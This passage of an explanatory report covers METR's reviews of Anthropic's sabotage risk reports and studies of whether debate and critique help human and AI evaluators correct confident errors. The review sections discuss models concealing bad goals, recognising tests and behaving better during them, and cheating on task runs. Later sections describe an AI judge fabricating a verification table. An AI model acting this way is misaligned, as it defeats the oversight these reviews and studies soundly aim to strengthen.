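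METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces a checklist of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on and asked Anthropic to confirm or reject. One was that Anthropic had not directly penalised the model for reasoning about deception. Anthropic initially replied that any such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the assessment. It blamed "internal miscommunications", which it said had become clear only because of METR's questions.

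METR didn't know the answer when it asked, but its question made Anthropic check something it had taken for granted, and that exposed the error. The internal team had at least as much access, yet it apparently missed the mistake in its review, perhaps because colleagues share assumptions that an outsider has to ask about. Neither Anthropic nor METR recorded how sure anyone was of the first answer, so the error was confident only in the sense that nobody had thought the answer needed checking.

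Anthropic also argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a bad goal might not be complex, since training could make a model conceal it by habit, without written reasoning. METR also thought that the model might recognise tests more easily than Anthropic claimed, and behave better during them. To show that it could detect misbehaviour, Anthropic had cited exercises in which auditors caught faults deliberately planted in other models. METR considered this weak evidence because those faults were common and easy to trigger, whereas the worrying ones would be rare and subtle. The bugs planted for CriticGPT to find have a similar limitation.

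An earlier draft of METR's review contained 6 significant and 17 minor objections, and the published version contained 3 significant and 9 minor ones. The two lists don't match exactly because METR added some objections between versions and Anthropic resolved others in conversation. Both teams of reviewers eventually agreed that the risk was very low. They corrected a factual error and several weak arguments but did not overturn the conclusion, and nobody has an independent way to check whether that conclusion was right.

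### Reviews of later risk reports

Anthropic continued to publish such assessments in 2026, but METR's reviews covered only some of them.

| Anthropic's assessment | Outside review | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | METR | Conclusion right, several supporting claims weak |
| Risk from automated research, one section of a broader report (February 2026) | METR | Conclusion right, Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
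| Broader report covering February to July (August 2026) | The trust that could request one had not done so | None |

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic again used both METR and its internal team. Anthropic had argued that the model's abilities were limited, relying mainly on a staff survey in which none of 16 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that three of the 16 had originally said such a replacement was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question at first, but METR worried that being singled out had put pressure on them.

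METR also had evidence from its own tests of how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete. It found 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, though its methods for the two weren't identical. It noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and said it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from such an assessment. After Anthropic revised the text, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

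METR was harsher about the section on the risk of an AI system automating research and development in some field. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and criticised the sample size and the wording of the questions. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed only because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported that conclusion. In its updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR still found the argument inadequate. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed these problems.

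Anthropic's August report was 186 pages long. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had not used its power to request an external review.

### Which reviews find errors

Access to the underlying evidence made several of these discoveries possible. ERROR's reviewer worked from the authors' data, and METR could question Anthropic's staff. Gaps in METR's access limited its ability to find mistakes. In 2025 it couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used for each model, and it had interviewed only one employee to check the company's answers to the checklist.

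Independence is harder to secure, because the organisation under review usually controls the evidence. METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic, according to Bowman, but it had signed a nondisclosure agreement that let the company inspect its review before publication. Anthropic made no changes to the review in 2025. For the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, which METR wants to remove from future agreements. METR has since assessed several AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which those companies had no right to approve. METR concedes that even this pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

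A reward gives people a reason to keep looking after a paper or report seems sound. The contrast between Arslan's form and his more irritating research suggests that a grievance can motivate people as well as cash can, though one scientist's experience is weak evidence. METR had neither incentive in the Anthropic reviews, but its job is to find weaknesses, and a reviewer who never found any would soon lose credibility.

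Requiring makers to answer their critics matters because many errors become visible only when makers try to justify their judgments. Anthropic discovered its mistake about training while replying to METR. ERROR can question authors who have agreed to a review, but it can only recommend a correction. Nemeth's participants could ignore the devil's advocate, and an easy way to do so was to think up more arguments for their original view.

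The ERROR and METR reviews combined these conditions to different degrees, so they can't show which condition matters most. A company could learn more by giving two outside teams the same evidence, asking one for an ordinary review and paying the other for each confirmed error.

Even a well-designed review will miss errors outside its scope. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) discloses an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. METR's reviews of sabotage and automated research had not examined those filters.

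## Does a confident evaluator drop a wrong judgment, and keep a right one, after a critique?

People who are sure of a wrong answer sometimes drop it after hearing the case against it. In one experiment, human judges changed a third of their strongly held wrong answers after an AI debate, compared with more than 60% of their weakly held ones. But some judges also gave up right answers. Because confident judgments are usually right, these losses almost cancelled the gains.

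### Trusted feedback and contested criticism

Two findings from psychology seem to conflict. One is confirmation bias, which Recchia and colleagues describe as a general tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs and undervalue information that contradicts them. It implies that people will discount advice that contradicts their views, and that a confident evaluator will be hard to correct.

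The other finding is that people are most likely to correct their most confident errors on a later test, provided someone tells them the right answer. Psychologists call this the hypercorrection effect. Butterfield and Metcalfe, who reported it in 2001, had expected the reverse because they thought a strongly held wrong answer would interfere with learning the right one. In five further experiments, *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect* (2010) replicated the effect, found that delaying the feedback did not weaken it, and ruled out trick questions as the cause.

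One possible reason is that people remember being wrong when they felt sure. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, a review of research on testing and learning, gives this explanation and adds that telling people they are wrong does little good unless they also get the correct answer.

The two findings are compatible because the information comes from different kinds of source. In a typical hypercorrection experiment, the experimenter knows the answer and has no reason to mislead anyone, so participants only have to remember what they see. An evaluator, however, can reject a critic's claim. The rater who passed the "/safedir" code would have to decide whether to believe CriticGPT's comment, and she might know that CriticGPT sometimes reports bugs that don't exist.

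Metcalfe and Eich (2019, *Memory and truth*) tested what happens when people can't be sure the feedback is true. In their first experiment, 29 Columbia University students answered 64 general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence in each answer. After a wrong answer the computer displayed the right one, and after a right answer it displayed a plausible wrong one, without indicating whether the displayed answer was true. The students had to memorise whatever appeared. Later, the researchers asked them for the factually correct answers. In a second experiment, another 29 students followed the same procedure but were told whether each displayed answer was true.

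| What students knew about the feedback | Wrong answers they had corrected by the final test | Right answers they had lost by the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Not told whether it was true | 48% | 40% |
| Told whether it was true | 66% | 15% |

Students who knew which feedback to trust corrected more errors and lost fewer right answers. On the final test, the hypercorrection effect was also clear in the second experiment but not in the first. These results are a poor guide to how an evaluator would respond to a critic, because some students simply forgot the answers and all of them were told to memorise the false ones. But they suggest that confident errors are easy to correct mainly when people trust the source of the feedback.

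In later experiments, Metcalfe and Eich randomly gave students true or false feedback. They measured the correlation, from −1 to 1, between a student's confidence in the original answer and the chance of remembering the answer shown as feedback. In the largest of these experiments, with 40 students and 128 questions, the correlation was 0.32 when the student had been wrong and the feedback was true, and 0.12 when both the student's answer and the feedback were false. When the student had been right and the feedback was false, it was −0.17, so the more confident students were in a right answer, the less likely they were to remember the false one.

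Confidence therefore protected right answers better than wrong ones. Metcalfe and Eich think people assess the feedback itself and can often tell when it is false, even though their stated confidence doesn't reflect this. But students who had made a confident mistake seemed unable to tell the right answer from a new wrong one. A critic that rightly rejects a confident error but suggests another wrong answer could leave the evaluator just as wrong as before.

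Butler, Fazio and Marsh report in *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* that some corrected errors later come back. This can't affect a label the evaluator has already changed, but the evaluator may make the same mistake again on a similar answer.

### Debates about COVID-19 claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied contested criticism on a subject about which many people already had firm opinions. The researchers recruited 68 people through Prolific, an online recruitment service, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. They gave the participants claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One was that homemade cloth masks block airborne particles less well than surgical masks.

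In each session, a judge marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then took part in either a debate or a consultancy, with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing every AI role. Both had three rounds, in which the AI systems cited sources and the judge could ask questions. Afterwards, the judge gave a new verdict and confidence rating. The consultant's assigned answer was right about half the time. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind, which lasted about 11 minutes on average.

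Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, final accuracy was 15.2 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, a gap the researchers emphasise. Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points both for these judges and for the other group. The rest of the gap for mainstream judges arose mostly because consultancy lowered their accuracy from 63.4% to 56.0%.

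The confidence ratings are more useful here than whether a judge was mainstream or sceptical, because they show how sure each judge was of the particular verdict that the AI systems then challenged or supported. A judge's outlook doesn't identify confident errors, since judges with mainstream views were wrong about more than a third of the claims and sceptics were right about more than half.

| Initial confidence | Wrong verdicts corrected after debate | Wrong verdicts corrected after consultancy | Right verdicts spoiled after debate | Right verdicts spoiled after consultancy |
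|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 61.5% | 53.6% | 11.8% | 40.7% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 50.0% | 46.5% | 20.2% | 35.6% |
| Strong (70–100) | 33.3% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 26.7% |

The more confident the judges were, the fewer errors they corrected, as expected from confirmation bias. Judges corrected more of their strongly held errors with consultancy than with debate, but the difference was not statistically significant. With consultancy, they also gave up about twice as many correct verdicts that they had held strongly, and that difference was significant.

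Consultancy is only a partial test of a critic, because the consultant often took the judge's side. In every debate, one of the two AI systems argued against the judge's first verdict, but the consultant did so in only 223 of 448 sessions. The figures of 41.9% and 26.7% therefore include many sessions in which nobody opposed the judge. They probably understate how often a lone opponent can change a judge's verdict, whether from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

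Rahman and colleagues report separate results for sessions in which the consultant opposed the judge's verdict, but they don't break these down by level of confidence. Judges corrected a wrong verdict 74.7% of the time and abandoned a right one 50.7% of the time. The researchers conclude that disagreement frequently triggered resistance, but these rates mean that judges gave way in about 133 of the 223 sessions, or 60%.

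Judges sometimes changed their minds without any opposition. When the consultant defended their verdicts, they still corrected 18.9% of the wrong ones and abandoned 10.4% of the right ones. Perhaps a weak argument in their favour made them doubt their position, or they reconsidered the claim on their own. We therefore can't attribute every correction that follows a critique to the critique itself.

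### Gains and losses among confident judges

The value of correcting one in three wrong verdicts depends on how many right verdicts the judges abandoned. The published percentages imply the following counts for the debate sessions.

| Initial confidence | Verdicts | Right at first | Corrected | Spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 34 | 16 | 4 | +20 points |
| Moderate | 159 | 89 | 35 | 18 | +11 points |
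| Strong | 229 | 160 | 23 | 21 | +1 point |

Nearly all the benefit of debate went to judges who already had doubts. After debate, confident judges corrected 23 errors but introduced 21 new ones, a net gain of two right verdicts. After consultancy, confident judges corrected 31 errors but changed 43 right verdicts to wrong ones, a net loss of 12.

The 23 corrections still matter, because a check run only when the judge is unsure would have missed those errors. But the corrections are hard to tell apart from the 21 spoiled verdicts. When a confident judge switched sides, the new verdict was right in 23 of 44 cases, little better than chance. A developer could treat such a switch as a reason to consult someone else instead of accepting the new verdict automatically. This would single out 44 of the 229 strongly held verdicts for review, and each of those 44 was wrong either before or after the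 debate, but it would not catch the 46 confident errors that survived.

The contrast between confidence levels doesn't prove that confidence itself made judges resistant. Rahman and colleagues did not assign confidence at random, and people may feel sure about different kinds of claims from those they feel unsure about. Most judges also contributed several sessions, so the 229 verdicts are not independent. "Strong" confidence started at 70 out of 100, so the group included some judges who were only fairly sure.

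Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after consultancy became about 20 points more confident, compared with about 10 points for debate. A failed attempt at correction can therefore leave an evaluator more confident in the error. Rahman and colleagues also calculated Brier scores, which average the squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. The score was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so the judges' stated confidence after consultancy was less accurate than an uninformative guess.

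### Debates about unfamiliar technologies

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments with 507 people and a much stronger debater, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The experiments covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs and mirror molecules. Each participant chose between two statements, rated their confidence, read a three-round debate and chose again. One pair concerned whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and then lost interest.

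In the main result, 92 people judged the same pair of statements before and after a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Of the 54 who were wrong at first, 19 corrected themselves, and of the 38 who were right, 4 changed to the wrong answer. The 80 people in the consultancy experiment did not improve. They corrected 16 of 39 wrong answers but changed 18 of 41 right answers to wrong ones. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73, a larger increase than debate produced.

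The size of the debate effect is uncertain. The 92 people started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the gain might have appeared if they had just reread the question and guessed differently. Carro and colleagues had no group that answered twice without reading anything in between. But two other groups, which started at about 50%, read the same kind of debate before a group discussion. One improved by 11 points and the other by 4. Across all three groups, people corrected about 35% of their wrong answers and changed about 16% of their right answers to wrong ones, for an overall gain of about 10 points.

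As in the COVID-19 study, less confident judges improved more than confident ones, but the difference was only about 4 to 5 points and was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues deliberately picked subjects on which people would have weak opinions, and average confidence before the debate was only 58 out of 100, so their results are better evidence about correcting guesses than firm convictions.

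They also found that people who were more confident after reading a debate were more often right. Overall, 61.3% of final answers were correct, compared with 75% of those given with confidence of 85 or more. Only 27.6% of answers were that confident, so a developer who accepted only those would discard most of the data, and a quarter of the answers they kept would still be wrong.

In another experiment, 89 people read a debate about one statement and then judged a different statement on the same topic. For example, a person who learned that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights might then be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. If the debate had corrected the broader mistaken belief that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, the second answer should have improved too. Participants got 58.4% of these questions right, not significantly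 better than chance, so it remains unclear whether correcting one judgment also corrects the misconception behind it.

### Groups of judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups of judges correct errors better than individual judges. They formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it, the highest final accuracy in the human experiments.

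Voting improved accuracy partly because of arithmetic. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right 42.5% of the time. Voting therefore lowers the score of a group that starts out mostly wrong and raises it once most members are right, so the gain from voting doesn't show that the voters found the debate more convincing.

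Discussing a debate after reading it did not clearly improve accuracy in two experiments. In one, people read a debate and then talked about it in small online groups. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. In the other, each person discussed the debate with two AI models assigned to opposite sides. Accuracy went from 54.3% before the discussion to 57.1% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

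### AI judges given false beliefs

Carro and colleagues repeated the debates with AI judges. They chose models weaker than the debater because debate is meant to help weaker evaluators supervise stronger systems. In some tests, the judges answered normally. In others, the researchers gave them instructions describing a true or false general belief about the topic. These are the results for three of the judges.

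| AI judge | Accuracy with no assigned belief, before and after debate | Accuracy with a false belief, before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

When assigned false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 became less accurate after a debate, even though it included the case for the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of its errors, but four-fifths of its final answers were still wrong. When assigned true beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 improved by about 2 points and GPT-5.2 by about 13, so debate seems to have strengthened whichever belief these two models already had. Without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 was the only judge to improve significantly, while the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

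After consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one side, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 11% to 21% when it had false beliefs and fell from 92% to 75% when it had true ones. Consultancy corrected more errors than debate did, but it also turned more right answers into wrong ones, as it had with the human judges.

An AI judge with an assigned belief may not respond to critique as an evaluator with a confident error would. Carro and colleagues told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but to reconsider if the debate provided strong enough reasons, so a judge that never changed its answer may just have been following the instruction to keep to that perspective. The models probably also knew many of the correct facts from their training, so their errors came as much from the assigned role as from what they knew. In an earlier study with more favourable results,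 Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the beliefs and demographic details of their human participants, and it reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for the participants themselves.

Requiring several AI judges to agree could make them less accurate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion with a required consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time, and those in the majority only 5.1%. Even without a required consensus, minority judges abandoned their answers 25.8% of the time when they were right, but corrected them only 17.7% of the time when they were wrong.

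Panels that mixed different models did better. In mixed panels of seven, minority judges switched to the majority's judgment 11.1% of the time when they were right and 27.8% when they were wrong, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had more varied demographic personas, so we can't tell from this experiment whether using different models caused the improvement.

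### Evaluators who already know the AI's answer

In the COVID-19 and technology experiments, judges formed their own view first. People who label AI output usually see the AI's answer before deciding whether it is right, and their confidence may come from the AI. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation with OpenAI models from 2023. They told participants that the AI was right most but not all of the time, and asked difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language.

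In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four questions after talking to an AI model. The model had answered exactly three of those four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Before the conversation, half the participants read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments moved less towards the model's answer. The average shift would have taken someone from 50% confidence in that answer to about 74% if they had read the arguments, compared with 83% if they had not.

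This caution helped participants who had read both arguments to be significantly more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly (73% with the arguments and 69% without), and neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting all the model's answers. Reading the arguments also made people's confidence less well calibrated, because people who defer to a model that is usually right are justified in their confidence most of the time.

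Participants gave a right answer in 72 cases where the model's original answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several questions, or both. A more capable model may contradict itself less when it is wrong, and catching its errors through contradictions would then stop working.

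The second study tested whether people correct more errors when they are told where to look. All 106 participants in the main comparison read an answer from GPT-4, then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate, such as the exact meaning of a particular Lojban word. Experts had confirmed that, whenever GPT-4 was wrong, at least one question on the list was likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Yet people with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without it.

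The lists were part of the problem, since experts thought only about 40% of the questions were useful. But participants also seem to have interpreted what they found in the model's favour. Recchia and colleagues suspect that confirming any one of the model's claims made people more confident in its conclusion. Confidence in wrong answers rose even though participants were offered $15 for each right answer. If a critique only raises a question, this kind of evaluator has to look for the answer and may come away reassured instead.

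Hiding the AI's answer until after the critique might help, but Recchia and colleagues warn that evaluators can often guess it. Someone asked to check whether a powerful AI system is trustworthy already knows the system will say it is. They may also believe that claim from the start, because the system has been right about so many other things.

### When critique does more good than harm

These correction and spoiling rates make it possible to estimate whether a critic will improve a set of labels. Let $e$ be the share of labels that are wrong, $c$ the critic's catch rate, $k$ the evaluator's correction rate, $f$ the critic's false alarm rate and $s$ the evaluator's spoiling rate. The change in the share of correct labels is then

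$$\Delta = e \times c \times k - (1-e) \times f \times s$$

The first term counts the errors that the critic finds and the evaluator corrects. The second counts the right labels that the critic wrongly attacks and the evaluator abandons. Critique breaks even when the two are equal, which happens at a false alarm rate of

$$f^{*} = \frac{e}{1-e} \times c \times \frac{k}{s}$$

No study has measured all five quantities in one setting, so the following example is not an experimental result. Its correction rate of 74.7% and spoiling rate of 50.7% come from Rahman and colleagues' experiment, if we count the consultant who opposed the judge as a critic. The catch rate of 60% is an assumption.

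Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong. The critic catches 60 of them, and the evaluator corrects about 45. If the critic also wrongly challenges 5% of the 900 correct labels, the evaluator abandons about 23 of those 45, leaving a net gain of 22 correct labels. If the critic wrongly challenges 20%, the evaluator abandons about 91, leaving a net loss of 46. The gains and losses cancel out when the critic wrongly challenges about 9.8% of the correct labels.

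Now suppose only 30 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. The same critic catches 18 of them, and the evaluator corrects about 13. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the evaluator also changes about 25 right labels to wrong ones, so a critic that improved the first set of labels makes this one worse. The break-even false alarm rate is about 2.7%. When evaluators are more accurate, there are fewer errors to correct and more right labels to lose, so the critic has to be more reliable to improve the labels.

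The same formula applies when someone defends the label against the critic, as one of the AI systems does in every debate. Across all confidence levels, the COVID-19 debates had a correction rate of about 44.8% and a spoiling rate of about 15.2%. The table uses the same assumed catch rate of 60%.

| Who the evaluator hears | Correction rate | Spoiling rate | Break-even false alarm rate, 10% of labels wrong | Break-even false alarm rate, 3% of labels wrong |
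|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic alone, all evaluators | 74.7% | 50.7% | 9.8% | 2.7% |
| Critic and defender, all evaluators | 44.8% | 15.2% | 19.7% | 5.5% |
| Critic and defender, confident evaluators only | 33.3% | 13.1% | 16.9% | 4.7% |

With a defender present, evaluators correct fewer errors but can tolerate about twice as many false alarms. If 10% of labels are wrong, adding a defender produces a larger net gain than an unopposed critic only when the critic's false alarm rate is above about 5.6%. If 3% are wrong, the threshold is about 1.6%.

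The last row shows a larger gain than the negligible one among confident judges in the COVID-19 debates because those judges heard a case against every verdict, right or wrong, which is equivalent to a catch rate and a false alarm rate of 100%. About 30% of their verdicts were wrong, so correcting a third of the errors barely made up for spoiling 13% of the right verdicts. A critic that objects selectively can do much better with the same evaluators, because it leaves most right verdicts unchallenged.

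Besides the catch rate, the calculation assumes that the critique caused every change of mind, although some judges switched even when the consultant agreed with them. It also assumes that every label is either right or wrong, so that abandoning a wrong one always produces a right one. Finally, it assumes that people who label data would respond like Rahman and colleagues' judges, who were wrong about 39% of the claims before the consultancy. Evaluators who get only 3% of their labels wrong probably know more about the subject, and may find false objections easier to dismiss.

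It also assumes that a false alarm is as persuasive as a consultant arguing as well as it can for a wrong answer. A bug that CriticGPT invents might be less convincing, particularly if the evaluator can run the code and see that it works, although judges don't always check the claims they could. Halving the spoiling rate would double the number of false alarms a developer could tolerate.

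## What happens when the evaluator cannot check the critique?

An evaluator who can't test a criticism can accept it on trust, ignore it, or judge it by how it sounds. None of these responses depends on whether the criticism is right. The rater of the "/safedir" code could test the criticism by creating one folder and running the function. But someone reading a critique of a long proof, or a claim about an unfamiliar software library, may have no test she can run in the time available.

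Judging an argument by how it sounds is risky even when both sides get to speak. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that changing one side's style of argument moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right.

### Stronger debaters, weaker judges

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied how AI judges respond to criticism of an answer they can see in full. The tasks had known right answers and consisted of 976 programming problems with hidden tests and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The study used five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge.

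The stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it. The same model also played a critic, which read the answer and chose whether to agree with it. After two rounds of argument, the judge marked the answer right or wrong. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. This consultancy is a fairer comparison than the COVID-19 study's, because no consultant had to defend an answer it hadn't chosen. The judges also marked the answers without seeing any arguments.

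Most of the proposed answers were right, so a judge could score well by approving everything. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers used a measure called macro-F1. It gives a judge one score for how well it identifies right answers and another for how well it identifies wrong ones, then averages the two. The score for either class is

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{2h + m + w}$$

where $h$ is the number of answers the judge correctly put in the class, $m$ is the number it should have put there but didn't, and $w$ is the number it put there by mistake.

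Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. A judge that approves all 100 is 80% accurate, but its F1 is 0.89 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.44. A judge that approves 72 of the right answers and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones is 84% accurate. Its F1 scores are 0.90 and 0.60, for a macro-F1 of 0.75. The second judge is far more useful, though its accuracy is only four points higher.

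| Debater and critic | Judge | Task | Errors, answer alone | Errors, consultancy | Errors, debate | Macro-F1, debate against consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 24.2% | 19.2% | 8.3% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 37.0% | 30.3% | 19.3% | +15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 21.7% | 19.5% | 12.1% | +14.0 points |
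| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 16.7% | 18.1% | 16.9% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 25.1% | 23.6% | 22.4% | −0.2 points |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in the first three rows. The differences in the last two were small enough to be due to chance, though the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points.

Where debate helped, the judges approved fewer wrong answers and rejected hardly any more right ones. Wrong answers that the judge approved fell from 18.3% to 8.3% of all answers for Gemini 3 Flash, from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus 4.5, and from 16.0% to 8.7% for Qwen3.5-35B.

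Part of the fall came from undoing harm that consultancy had done. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it approved wrong answers in 16.0% of cases, slightly fewer than after a debate. But it also rejected right answers in 21.0% of cases, and debate cut this to 0.8%. The critic helped this judge mainly by agreeing with right answers that the judge would otherwise have rejected.

### Claims to verify and testimony to accept

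Elasky and colleagues think debate helped only when the critic gave the judge a "usable advantage". The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to treat the critic's objection as a claim to verify against the problem. A judge that treats the objection as testimony only reports what each side said and decides whom to believe.

To see which of these the judges did, the researchers had Claude Opus review samples of the verdicts and record whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. The table gives the rates for correct verdicts.

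| Judge | Judge's errors, answer alone | Critic's errors | Verdicts with real checking, consultancy | Verdicts with real checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 9% | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 22% | 11% | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 17% | 20% | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25% | 24% | 67% | 53% |

In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was at best barely better than the judge. The judges also did less checking once a critic had spoken, seemingly because they relied on the critique instead. Checking fell further when they saw only the critic's opening statement, with gpt-oss-20B checking in 16% of its correct verdicts and Qwen3-4B in 25%.

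The critic's own ability matters less than how it compares with the judge's. The Opus 4.6 critic objected to about 49% of the wrong answers and the gpt-oss-120B critic to about 47%, yet only the Opus judge improved. It had far more to gain, because on its own it made more than twice as many errors as the gpt-oss judge. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B shrank the advantage of debate over consultancy from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the larger judge did much better without a debate but no better after one.

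The researchers tested only five pairings, so they call their explanation a hypothesis that fits their experiments. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either is enough alone. More capable judges may simply be better at everything, including checking. Nobody compared the AI reviewer's ratings of the verdicts with human ratings. The main results also combine the judges' confident and doubtful verdicts, so they don't show how judges respond to criticism when they are sure.

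### Two wrong programs

One programming problem asked for a tree, a branching diagram of connected points, with a given number of points. The size of a point's subtree is the number of points at or below it, and these sizes had to add up to a given total. The proposed program rejected any total smaller than the number of points, but this rule allows some impossible totals. With three points, it allows totals of three and four, although the smallest possible total is five, because the top point counts three and each of the two below it counts one.

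Qwen3.5-35B, judging the program alone, tried the examples supplied with the problem and approved it. The critic then pointed out that the smallest total for $n$ points is $2n-1$. The judge derived this for itself, tried three points with a total of three, which neither debater had tested, and found that the program accepted this impossible request. The critic had given the judge a reason to test a new case, and the judge could confirm the error without trusting the critic.

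In another problem, the right output for an input of zero was 1, but the program printed 4. The critic identified zero as the input that would expose the bug but misquoted the program's output. Checking would have taken only a few lines of working. Instead, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table in which it claimed that the program printed 1 because of a special rule for zero, which the program did not have. It dismissed the critic and approved the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

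In this case, a confident error persisted despite a valid critique that was easy to check. The table looked like verification, which shows why a developer can't tell from a verdict's appearance whether the judge has checked anything.

Telling judges to check the code themselves does not reliably solve the problem. The standard instructions for the programming tasks already told them to trace the code and to trust neither side. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and other sceptical instructions, Qwen3.5-35B became better at judging answers alone, and its macro-F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.75. gpt-oss-20B's score fell from 0.79 to 0.72, perhaps partly because it produced more verdicts in an unreadable format. Under the original instructions, Qwen3.5-35B once rejected a correct program that both debaters had approved. The reason it gave was that a line would overwrite the wrong item in a list,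 but the line just above prevented this.

Critics also invent faults. In one case, a critic traced a correct program but left out a step that updated a running count, and concluded that the output was wrong. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same faulty trace. Critics wrongly objected to right answers in 3.0% to 10.7% of programming tasks, but in only 0.8% to 1.7% of logic puzzles. The researchers suggest that a false puzzle rule is hard to defend because the judge can check it against several worked examples, whereas a false account of a program sounds plausible to anyone who isn't running it.

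A sound check can still be scored as wrong if the answer key is faulty. In an earlier trial on BigCodeBench, a widely used set of programming tasks, judges appeared to endorse 90% of wrong answers after debate, compared with 30% when they saw the answer alone. The researchers traced the increase to ambiguous instructions and broken tests. One test required three files with the same name in one folder, which no file system allows. Both debaters' programs gave the files different names, and the judge rightly approved them, but the test failed them. An AI-assisted review of the debates and tests flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, including 9 of 10 that users had already reported.

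### The value of one critique

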